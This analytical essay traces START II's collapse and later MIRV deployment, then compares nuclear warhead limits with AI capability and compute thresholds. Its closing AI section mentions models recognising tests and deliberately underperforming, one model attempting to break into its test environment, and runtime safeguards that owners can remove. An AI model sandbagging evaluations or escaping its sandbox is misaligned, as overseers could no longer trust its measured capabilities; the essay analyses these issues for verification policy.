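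These worries point to a weakness in the case for START II. Putting only one warhead on each missile makes a silo less worth attacking, but it also makes the missiles that survive an attack easier to stop. If one side builds a large defence, it may be more willing to strike first even though the other side's missiles are poor targets. A ban on MIRVed ICBMs is therefore much safer for a weaker country if there is also a limit on defences.

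### Approval with conditions

The Communists lost ground in the parliamentary election of December 1999, and Yeltsin resigned at the end of the month. His successor, Vladimir Putin, made the treaty a priority and asked the Duma in person to support it. On 14 April 2000 the Duma approved START II by 288 votes to 131, with four abstentions; 226 votes were needed. The Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, judged that the arguments were no more compelling than before and that the change in the Duma's membership had decided the vote. The upper house approved the treaty on 19 April by 122 votes to 15.

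Article 9 of the Federal Law on Ratification set the condition that kept START II out of force. Russia would exchange ratification documents only after the United States had ratified the 1997 protocol and a set of missile-defence agreements signed on the same day:

| Agreement of 26 September 1997 | Purpose |
|---|---|
| START II protocol | To extend the deadlines for reductions |
| Memorandum on succession | To make former Soviet republics parties to the ABM Treaty |
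| Two agreed statements | To separate permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from restricted defences against strategic ones |
| Agreement on confidence-building measures | To reassure each side about the other's defences against shorter-range missiles |

The memorandum was especially difficult for the Senate because approving it would have confirmed that the ABM Treaty still applied, and some senators thought the treaty should lapse so that the United States could build a larger missile defence. In April 2000 the Carnegie Endowment called Senate rejection "all but certain". According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Helms announced on 26 April that his committee would not consider any arms control agreement with Russia before the November elections.

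Other parts of the Russian law provided for a quick exit even if the treaty entered into force. Article 2 listed events that would justify withdrawal, including an American departure from the ABM Treaty, nuclear weapons on the territory of new NATO members, and economic difficulties that made it impossible for Russia to comply. Under Article 4, if there was no START III by the end of 2003, the president would have to consult parliament about what to do with START II. This reading assumes that the English translation left out a "not", as it seems to have done.

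Article 4 also described the next treaty that parliament wanted. That treaty should prevent a rapid increase in warheads on any type of launcher, which would deal with the American reserve. It should also let Russia choose the structure of its forces to suit its budget. Diakov and Podvig had found similar demands in the earlier draft and concluded that they amounted to revising the key elements of START II. The freedom to choose a structure could easily have included keeping the MIRVed ICBMs that the Duma agreed to ban in the same law.

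The United States could have made its own reductions without waiting for START II, but Congress was reluctant to allow this. The Senate's 1996 resolution required the president to consult the Senate and certify that the cuts served national security before reducing forces below the level planned under START I. In May 2000 the House Armed Services Committee rejected a proposal to unilaterally reduce forces to START II levels.

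The Senate had not voted on the 1997 package when President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said within days that START II would never enter into force. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

### Which obstacle was enough?

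The quarrels over Iraq, Kosovo and NATO would not have kept START II from entering into force on their own. They twice stopped an imminent Duma vote, but the Duma approved the treaty just a year after the war over Kosovo began, with its complaints about NATO still unresolved. An earlier vote would probably not have saved the treaty either, because the draft law published on 9 December 1998 already made the exchange of documents depend on American ratification of the agreements that separated the two kinds of missile defence, according to NTI. Even if the bombing of Iraq had started a month later, START II would most likely have reached the same deadlock with the Senate in 1999.

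The role of the treaty's unequal burden is harder to judge. The Duma's main complaints about cost and stored warheads were reasonable, and the 1997 agreements did not resolve most of them. Yet a majority eventually voted for the treaty, which suggests that the burden alone would not have defeated it. The vote is fairly weak evidence, though, because deputies knew that the Senate might never approve the missile-defence agreements. They could therefore please Putin and put pressure on Washington without giving up any missiles.

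The expense of START II for Russia hurt the treaty's chances in large part by delaying ratification. The treaty that the Senate approved in 1996 had no legal link to missile defence. If the Duma had ratified the same text that year, START II could have entered into force without another Senate vote, and Russia would have had to meet its interim limits by December 2001. Russia could still have withdrawn when the United States left the ABM Treaty, but it would already have cut up many of its heavy missiles. A treaty less expensive for Russia would have had a much better chance of passing in time.

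By 2000 the link to missile defence was enough to stop the treaty. Russia would not exchange ratification documents until the United States approved the agreements, and 67 senators were unlikely to vote for them. Even if they had, the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would have given Russia its stated reason to leave START II before it had to complete the ban. The ban was also part of the reason for the link, because Russian deputies would have had less to fear from a few American interceptors if Russia could have kept several warheads on each land-based missile.

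Russia's actions in 2002 suggest that it did not regret losing the ban. Putin had told the Duma in April 2000 that if the United States destroyed the ABM Treaty, Russia would pull out of the whole system of agreements on strategic nuclear forces. But when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, Russia stayed in START I. It had also just signed a new treaty with the United States, on 24 May, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. The Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance* notes that the new treaty did not address MIRVs on land-based missiles. Russia therefore kept limits on American strategic forces without having to give up the SS-18, as START II would have required.

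## Single-warhead missiles by choice and the return of MIRVs after 2002

After START II collapsed in June 2002, the United States and Russia could both keep land-based missiles with several warheads. The United States gave them up anyway, and Russia built new ones. The table compares the forces that the Congressional Research Service had expected under START II with those of early 2026:

| Land-based missiles | Expected under START II | Early 2026 |
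|---|---|---|
| United States | 500 missiles, 500 warheads | 400 missiles, 400 warheads |
| Russia | 805 missiles, 805 warheads | About 324 missiles, about 892 warheads |

The American figures for 2026 come from The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. The Russian figures are estimates from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), part of a regular survey by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States has roughly the land-based force that START II would have required, while Russia has a small version of the force that American negotiators had wanted to ban.

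### Limits on the total only

The Moscow Treaty of May 2002 limited each country to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads, but it set no separate limit for any kind of missile and did not define a deployed warhead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), the United States counted bomber weapons stored at bomber bases and Russia did not. The limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the last day of the reduction period.

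START I remained in force alongside it, so its limits on warheads per missile still applied. They ended when START I expired in December 2009, and the two governments did not replace them.

New START, which entered into force on 5 February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It did not limit heavy missiles or throw-weight. According to the Congressional Research Service, these limits were dropped because officials worried less about Cold War models of crisis stability and because the United States wanted to decide the make-up of its own force. The Duma had asked for the same freedom in its law of 2000.

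New START also replaced START I's attributed numbers with a count of the reentry vehicles actually on each missile, so one Minuteman III could count as one warhead and another in the next silo as three. Each government declared its total every six months. Up to ten times a year, the other side could send inspectors to a base, where the hosts gave them a list of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and checked its number. The order mattered because the hosts had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose.

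Each country declared its own warhead total. Inspectors never counted all the warheads, but their random checks made it risky to lie. Bombers were an exception to the rule of counting actual weapons. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead because neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

Under this method, a government that took a warhead off one missile could deploy another elsewhere. SALT II had given no such credit for removing warheads, and START I had limited it. A government could just as easily put several warheads back on a missile whenever it had room under the limit of 1,550, as long as it updated its list.

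Together, the limits on missiles and warheads allowed an average of about 2.2 warheads on each missile or bomber. In September 2022, the last time both countries supplied data, the United States had 1,420 warheads on 659 missiles and bombers, or 2.2 each, and Russia had 1,549 on 540, or 2.9 each. A country that could not afford 700 missiles could reach 1,550 warheads only by putting more on each missile. The treaty therefore mildly encouraged Russia to build MIRVed missiles.

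### One warhead on every Minuteman III

The Air Force retired the last of its 50 MX (Peacekeeper) missiles in 2005, although no treaty required it to. It left the silos intact, so the missiles' 500 warheads still counted under START I even though they were gone. New START allowed a cheaper way to retire a silo, and the Air Force planned to fill these with gravel.

The Obama administration then announced in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review that every Minuteman III would carry one warhead, to reduce the incentive for either side to strike first. The Air Force finished the change in 2014. Treaty data for September 2022, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, show 396 warheads on 396 Minuteman IIIs and 981 warheads on 220 Trident submarine missiles.

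New START required the United States to cut its total, but it could have made the cut in other ways. To show how much the country gave up, the table compares the actual force with two alternatives. It assumes 43 deployed bombers, the number in the treaty data, and an attacker that aims two warheads at each silo.

| Minuteman III force | Warheads on land | Warheads needed to attack the silos | Room left for submarine warheads under 1,550 |
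|---|---|---|---|
| 396 missiles, 3 warheads each | 1,188 | 792 | 319 |
| 132 missiles, 3 warheads each | 396 | 264 | 1,111 |
| 396 missiles, 1 warhead each (actual) | 396 | 792 | 1,111 |

With three warheads on every land-based missile, the United States would have had to remove about two thirds of the warheads on its submarines, where they were safest. With only 132 fully loaded missiles, it could have closed 264 silos and saved the cost of running them, but an attacker would have had far fewer silos to destroy. The actual force, with one warhead on each missile, gives an attacker the most silos to destroy and leaves the most warheads for submarines.

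Russia now has about 892 warheads deployed on land-based missiles. To attack 400 Minuteman silos with two warheads each, it would need 800 of them. At the 80 percent chance of success per warhead used in earlier examples, the attack would destroy about 384 American warheads, fewer than half the number used. General Shalikashvili had promised the Senate a result like this in 1995, assuming that Russia would also be limited to single warheads, but the United States got it without any change on the Russian side.

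The Russian missiles are still attractive targets, though. An American attack on 40 SS-18s would take 80 warheads and destroy about 38 missiles. At ten warheads per missile, Russia would lose up to 384 warheads, nearly five for each American warhead fired. American restraint reduced Russia's reason to strike first, but it did not reduce the pressure on Russian leaders to launch their missiles before losing them.

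The United States also kept the warheads it removed. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, estimate a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 are deployed. Most of the others are in storage so that the military can load them if it needs to. Going by the missiles deployed in September 2022, there was this much room for them:

| Missiles | Warheads in September 2022 | At full load | Warheads that could be added |
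|---|---|---|---|
| 396 Minuteman IIIs | 396 | 1,188 | 792 |
| 220 Trident IIs | 981 | 1,760 | 779 |

The figure for the Minuteman III is an upper bound. To reach it, the Air Force would have to fit platforms that hold several warheads and find enough suitable warheads, and it is unclear how long that would take or what it would cost.

### Old missiles and new ones in Russia

Podvig had expected the newest SS-18s to last until 2009–2011. Russia began retiring them in 2021, but about 40 were still in service in March 2026, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Each can still carry up to ten warheads. In 2022, Russian state media showed a video of a bus with room for fourteen, and Kristensen and colleagues believe the other four places hold decoys. They also think Russia has removed some warheads from these missiles to stay within New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. If so, the treaty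 reduced the number of warheads on the most heavily armed missile in the world, even though it set no limit on warheads per missile.

Russia retired the six-warhead version of the SS-19 but converted a small number of the missiles to carry the Avangard, a glide vehicle that manoeuvres through the atmosphere on its way to the target.

Russia's main new missile, the Yars, can carry up to three warheads. It is a modified version of the SS-27, the single-warhead missile that Russia would have built in large numbers under START II. START I barred countries from adding warheads to an existing type of missile, but Russia began deploying the Yars only as that treaty was running out.

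The number of Yars missiles grew from about 150 in December 2020 to about 207 in March 2026, roughly eleven a year. This is close to the ten a year that Podvig had assumed in 1998 for single-warhead missiles. With three warheads each, the 207 missiles can carry 621 warheads instead of 207. Russia avoided the cost that had troubled the Duma by building the same few missiles and putting more warheads on each. It also still fears that American missile defences could one day stop a retaliatory strike, and several warheads per missile make such a strike harder to stop.

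Russia has, or recently had, 78 single-warhead SS-27s, and it is now replacing them with the Yars as well. Kristensen and colleagues write that this could add several hundred warheads, but their own figures imply an increase of 156, from one warhead to three on each of the 78 missiles.

By the reasoning behind START II, the Yars is less harmful than the missiles the treaty was meant to restrict, because many Yars missiles are carried on trucks and none has more than three warheads. But one version, the Yars-S, reportedly carries more powerful warheads for hardened targets.

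The Sarmat, which is meant to replace the SS-18, fits the old description of a destabilising missile much better. It is a heavy, silo-based missile that will probably carry up to ten warheads along with decoys. Russia had planned to introduce it in 2018. It flew successfully in April 2022, but in September 2024 a failed test badly damaged its launch silo. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that a test in 2025 also damaged the launch site.

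On 12 May 2026 Russia announced a second successful flight of the Sarmat, to a test range about 5,700 kilometres away. Satellite images from March had shown six nearly complete silos at Uzhur in Siberia, but apparently no Sarmat on duty. If Sarmats eventually fill all 46 silos available to them, they could carry about 460 warheads in total, less than a sixth of what the SS-18s carried in 1990.

### After New START expired

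Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped supplying data, though it said it would keep to the limits. When it last reported, it was one warhead below the ceiling, so loading one more missile could have put it over. In January 2025 the State Department concluded that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads during parts of 2024, but was confident that there had been no large breach.

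The Federation of American Scientists (2025) noted that under President Biden the American debate had already turned to ways of increasing the arsenal. Supporters of an increase point mostly to China, because a force big enough to cover Russian targets may be too small to cover Chinese ones as well.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after it expired. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the Trump administration turned the offer down. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called New START a "bad deal". Putin's offer would have kept the treaty's limits on totals but still set no limit on the number of warheads per missile.

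The first American increase came within days, when the Navy began putting more missiles on some submarines, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). To comply with New START, the Navy had planned to disable four of the 24 launch tubes on each submarine. Reopening those tubes on all 14 submarines would make room for 56 more missiles, which would carry about 250 warheads at the average number per missile in 2022.

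The Air Force said it was ready to put more warheads on the Minuteman III if ordered to. On 3 March it tested one with two unarmed reentry vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. The test is weak evidence of a plan to deploy more, since New START had not banned such flights. In February, the Bulgarian news report *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52* (Dir.bg) said that Washington had not officially decided to increase its forces.

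The decision also affects the Sentinel, which will replace the Minuteman III. The Air Force had planned to give the Sentinel one warhead. The programme is about 81 percent over its original cost and at least four years late, so the Minuteman III will have to serve until at least 2050. That leaves a long time in which a president could order the extra warheads loaded.

Russia has indicated that it will stay within the old limits for now, and Putin has said he will reconsider in 2027. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent, though the roughly 810 strategic warheads they count in storage would allow an increase of only about 45 percent. Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days and fully load its submarines within months, but changing the load on all its land-based missiles could take several years. A sudden Russian breakout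 with MIRVed ICBMs, which worried the Senate in 1995, is therefore unlikely, but without inspections the United States would find a gradual one harder to measure.

Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" treaty that includes China. China has little reason to agree because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, including retired ones, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

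### China, India and Pakistan

Of these three countries, only China has deployed MIRVs. The US Defense Department reported in 2015 that China had put them on some of its DF-5s, which are large silo-based missiles. Analysts think the newer DF-41 can also carry several warheads.

But China's recent expansion consists mostly of more missiles and silos. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads and more ICBM launchers than either the United States or Russia. The United States has at least 400 launchers, so China would have fewer than 1.6 warheads per launcher even if all its warheads were on ICBMs, and many are for submarines and shorter-range missiles.

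The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed a vehicle for loading DF-31-family missiles into silos, and analysts generally credit those missiles with one warhead each. If the new silos hold these missiles, China has spread its warheads over many aim points, much as the Scowcroft Commission wanted the United States to do. China also stores most of its warheads away from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda think no more than about 34 warheads were deployed, which makes a sudden Chinese first strike hard to imagine, however many warheads each missile can carry.

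India and Pakistan have only tested MIRVs. India flew its Agni-V missile with several warheads in March 2024. Pakistan announced a test of its Ababeel missile in 2017 and another in 2023, and said the programme was a response to missile defences in the region. The yearbook chapter describes both countries as still pursuing the capability. India has about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170.

Losing one multiple-warhead missile matters more when arsenals are this small. In its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan, India used conventional weapons against air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Ten missiles with three warheads each would hold almost a fifth of Pakistan's arsenal, and a Pakistani commander who saw such bases under attack might launch the missiles rather than risk losing them.

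### Why did the United States do it?

The American decision can be read as a success for the stability argument. The Obama administration gave stability as its reason, and it kept 396 silos with one warhead each when 132 with three each would have held the same number for less money. However, politicians from the states with missile bases had their own reasons to keep the silos open.

Other evidence suggests that officials took the stability argument seriously. In the 1980s the United States had wanted to ban mobile missiles, partly because it could not find and attack them. In the New START talks it accepted Russia's point that hard-to-find missiles make both sides safer, and it dropped the special limits on them. The stability argument was not the only reason, since fear of cheating had also faded by then.

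A less flattering explanation is that the United States no longer needed MIRVs on land. In September 2022, 71 percent of its missile warheads were on submarines, and the Trident II is accurate enough to threaten silos. By the estimates for 2026, only 44 percent of Russia's missile warheads are on submarines. Under a ceiling of 1,550 warheads, every extra American warhead in a silo would have meant one fewer on a submarine. The United States gave up very little by reducing the Minuteman III to one warhead, and it kept the means to reverse the decision.

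The behaviour of the other countries mostly fits this explanation. Russia depends more on its land-based missiles and has kept several warheads on them. India's submarine force is still small and Pakistan's sea-based weapons are still in development, and both are working on MIRVs for land-based missiles. China fits less well, since it has MIRVs but seems to be filling its new silos with single-warhead missiles.

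Submarines and the limit on total warheads probably explain why the United States was willing to remove warheads from its land-based missiles. The stability argument better explains why it spread the remaining warheads so evenly. The argument's influence was modest, because the change it supported already suited American planners. A harder test would be a country that gave up MIRVs on land while it still relied on them. Russia agreed to do so in 1993 but never had to follow through.

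The end of New START could provide some better evidence, because the treaty's ceiling no longer forces the United States to choose between warheads in silos and warheads at sea. Loading more missiles on submarines, as the Navy has begun to do, is consistent with either explanation. If the Air Force puts two or three warheads back on the Minuteman III, it will be much harder to argue that Washington had accepted the case for single warheads.

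## Whether AI limits should target dangerous capabilities or training scale

Rules on artificial intelligence can also limit either the amount of computation that goes into a system or what the system can do. Developers train a large AI model by running text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. A scale threshold triggers a rule when training compute reaches a set amount, while a capability threshold depends on tests, such as whether the model can break into well-defended computers.

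### The rules in late 2026

The main laws use training scale. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most advanced ones, starts at 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, used the same figure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions another measure of scale, a training cost of $100 million, from a bill that the state's governor vetoed.

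Companies wrote the main capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level.

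Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

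| Rule or proposal | Where the line is | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations | Extra duties |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 training operations | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents |
| Proposed international limits | 10^24 to 10^27 training operations | Supervision in some proposals, a ban in others |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Advanced cyberattacks without human help | Stronger safeguards |
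| Anthropic's CB-1 | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Protections against misuse |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Expertise for new chemical or biological weapons | Stronger protections |

The figures for international limits come from a list of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Only some of these proposals are caps, which no one may exceed. The two laws and the company levels are thresholds that trigger duties. SALT II was a cap, because it prohibited an eleventh warhead on an SS-18 whatever precautions the Soviet Union took.

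In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model would reach the Critical level. It delayed parts of the model's development, trained it to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company then judged the remaining risk low enough and released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that it was Critical. Only a small group of testers initially got access to the most advanced cyber functions. A cap set at the Critical level would have barred OpenAI from keeping the model at all.

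*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that the current rules cover what developers should do as capability rises but include little about who else may obtain that capability. OpenAI followed its own policy in deciding this when it chose a limited release.

An actual capability cap would need governments. In September 2026, 22 political leaders launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the UN General Assembly. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, they want the UN to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when systems cross capability thresholds. This proposal too is closer to a warning system than a cap, and neither the United States nor China signed the call.

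The United States and China have agreed on a smaller step, a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Experts told Voice of America (VOA), in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that the governments would still have to settle how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, describes mutual warning as a weaker bargain than a capability cap but a useful one, because development can continue. A larger bargain looks unlikely soon. In November Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

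### Who has compared AI with nuclear treaties

The most detailed comparison is Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which Baker wrote mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures. Baker also argued that, with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty should raise no foreseeable problem worse than the ones nuclear inspectors had managed. But this conclusion covers only training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and it assumes that engineers can build secure ways to check those chips without exposing private data.

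In a footnote, Baker gives an example of a capability cap, without endorsing it, that would require training of a large model to stop once its offensive cyber skills reached a set level on an objective test. Baker's review of arms limitation treaties covers SALT I, START I and New START, among others, but omits SALT II and START II, the two that limited warheads per missile.

Later work has mostly drawn on the same treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, names START and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as common models for limits on military AI. It reports that proposals for these limits often focus on specific, well-defined capabilities, because broad bans are hard to agree on and software is hard to verify. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites START I and New START. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*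 (2023), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, covers arms control more broadly.

The National Institute for Public Policy calls it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI, which it regards as a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons. This is a serious objection to copying a missile treaty, but it does not settle whether AI limits should target capabilities or training scale. Unless a source is named, the parallels below with SALT II and START II are inferences from the treaty history.

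### Is there one dangerous property?

The case for limiting warheads per missile rested on one number in a simple formula. Analysts agreed on what to count, even though they disagreed about accuracy and Soviet intentions.

No comparable formula exists for AI. The closest case is probably cyber capability. An attack that relies on an unknown flaw stops working once the defender repairs the flaw. If two rival states both have models that find flaws quickly, each has some reason to use its attacks before the other side's repairs block them. A government with vulnerable missiles faces similar pressure to launch them before losing them.

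But the same capability lets a defender find the flaws first, and OpenAI gives security teams special access to Astra for this purpose. Putting ten warheads on a missile, by contrast, did not help anyone protect a silo. Whether a cyber capability makes the world more dangerous depends on who has it, how quickly they can repair their systems and how many attackers can also get it. A cap would take the capability away from both attackers and defenders.

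A model that could design a new biological weapon is a better candidate for a cap, since there is much less legitimate need for that skill. The case for a limit rests on preventing misuse and accidents rather than on crisis stability, because the danger has little to do with striking first. A small group might use the weapon even if it gained no military advantage.

### Can anyone count it?

An inspector under START I could count the covered cones on a missile in 15 minutes. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", so someone has to decide how many is "many" and which systems count as hardened. OpenAI's staff made that judgment about their own company's product, using automated tests and expert assessments.

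Experts gave Astra a well-defended browser and operating system to attack. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but weaker evidence that Astra had crossed a particular threshold, because the threshold is vague.

A numerical score would be clearer, but the test behind it can quickly go out of date. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. If a treaty had set its cap as an ExploitBench score, memorised answers could have put a less capable model over the limit, and a much stronger model could only have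 matched Astra's score.

Once the negotiators of 1979 had agreed that an SS-18 carried ten warheads, that number meant the same thing every year. AI negotiators, by contrast, would have to keep agreeing on new tests, and each side would know which tests its own models were likely to pass.

The company subject to a capability threshold can also redefine it. According to ConductAtlas, CB-2 used to be about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and Anthropic changed it to be about replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may have been, but under START I neither government could have changed the agreed definition of a warhead on its own.

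Chemical and biological tests are also slow to repeat. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 and noted that this finding depends on evaluations that people must run. An international inspector would need similar experts and similar access to the model.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) identifies a more basic gap in AI verification. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts from either side can confirm. Researchers are trying to determine a model's capabilities from its weights, but they do not yet have a method whose results the whole field would accept.

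### Does a test show the maximum?

SALT II's tested-maximum rule worked because a country that wanted to put more warheads on a missile had to flight-test it in view of the other side's radars before relying on it. But a developer can test an AI model indoors without outsiders knowing.

A weak test result may also be poor evidence that a model lacks a capability, because testers can miss it if they use poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers can improve a model's results by giving it more computation when it runs. A test with a small computing budget therefore gives a lower bound on the model's capability, but a cap requires an upper bound.

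Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack once in every 200 attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that a tester sees no success in n attempts is (1 − 1/200)^n:

| Attempts | Chance of no success | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 percent | 39 percent |
| 1,000 | Under 1 percent | Over 99 percent |

A tester who stopped after 100 attempts would probably conclude that the model could not do it. Someone who later made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Running software one more time costs very little, whereas no government could have flown an SS-18 a thousand times to see whether an eleventh warhead would work.

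A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. OpenAI gave two models extremely hard security tasks along with an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break in in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better behaved, which may be right, but the result would be the same if Astra had recognised that it was being tested. This matters for a cap on capabilities because a model that can identify a test could deliberately do badly on it, or its owner could train it to do so.

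In 1979, a country that tested its missile with fewer warheads than it could carry gave up confidence that the missile would work with a heavier load. An AI developer under a capability cap, however, could give inspectors a poor demonstration and keep a better way of using the model to itself. A treaty would therefore have to judge a model's capability by the best result anyone had obtained with any version of it and any tools. Inspectors would also need the right to run their own tests.

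### Can a removed capability come back?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on the same day in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, Fable has classifiers on top of the shared model. These programs screen requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous.

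When a country removed warheads from a missile, START I often required it to fit a smaller platform, so that putting them back would take new hardware. Fable, by contrast, keeps all its capabilities, and safeguards block the use of some of them. An earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worked the same way. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes their safeguards as settings applied while the model runs, separate from its weights. Anthropic could presumably change such settings far faster than a missile crew could put warheads back.

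The safeguards are still useful because an ordinary user of Fable cannot switch the classifiers off, just as a passer-by cannot put warheads on a missile. But the classifiers provide no protection against Anthropic itself, a government that takes control of the company, or a thief who copies only the weights.

A treaty could count such a model in two ways. Under SALT II's rule, which gave no credit for removing warheads, Fable would count as Mythos. It would get credit for its safeguards under New START's rule, which counted the warheads actually loaded. The New START rule suits rules about what the public can do with a model, because the public only has access to the restricted version. A treaty between rival governments would need the SALT II rule, since each would worry about what the other could do with the classifiers off.

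The difference matters to Anthropic, which released the earlier model in two forms because of its powerful capabilities. According to Nachez, it reserved Mythos 5 for a restricted group of cyber defenders.

OpenAI also trained Astra itself to refuse dangerous requests, which changes the weights. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other safeguards to catch what gets through. A missile with nine of its ten warheads removed will always arrive with one, but refusal training does not work every time, and it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model.

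A developer could also try to remove the knowledge from the weights, which would be closer to fitting a smaller platform. But the owner would still have the data and methods to train it back in, and wouldn't need to retrain at all if anyone had kept a copy of the old weights.

### Who would bear the cost?

The ban in START II would have required Russia to replace more of its land-based force than the United States, which made it hard to win support for the treaty in Moscow. A capability cap would also affect countries unequally, depending on where governments set it. A cap just below the Critical level would take Astra away from the United States, while a country without such a model would lose only the prospect of one. If the rule allowed existing models but banned new ones, the greater burden would fall on the country without one. China would see this much as the Soviet Union saw the American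 offer in 1970 to ban MIRV tests, made when the United States had nearly finished its own.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Some Americans have the opposite fear. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China is behind in both models and chips, and therefore gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to catch up.

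Governments would more readily accept a cap set slightly above the best existing model than one set below it. SALT II capped warheads per missile at numbers the two countries had already tested, so neither had to give up any warheads. But a cap above the best existing model would leave every present danger in place, and it would work only if governments could measure that model accurately enough to set the cap just above it.

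Limits on training scale would also affect the two countries unequally. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chinese delegation soon raised these export controls when the two governments held talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. A high cap on training compute would probably restrict American companies first, because they have more chips. Chinese negotiators might still object if the export controls stayed in place, since China would then face two limits on its computing power and the United States only one.

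Capability rules also burden people who are not developers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Scale thresholds burden fewer people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a rule triggered by compute affects almost no one else.

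### The case for limiting scale

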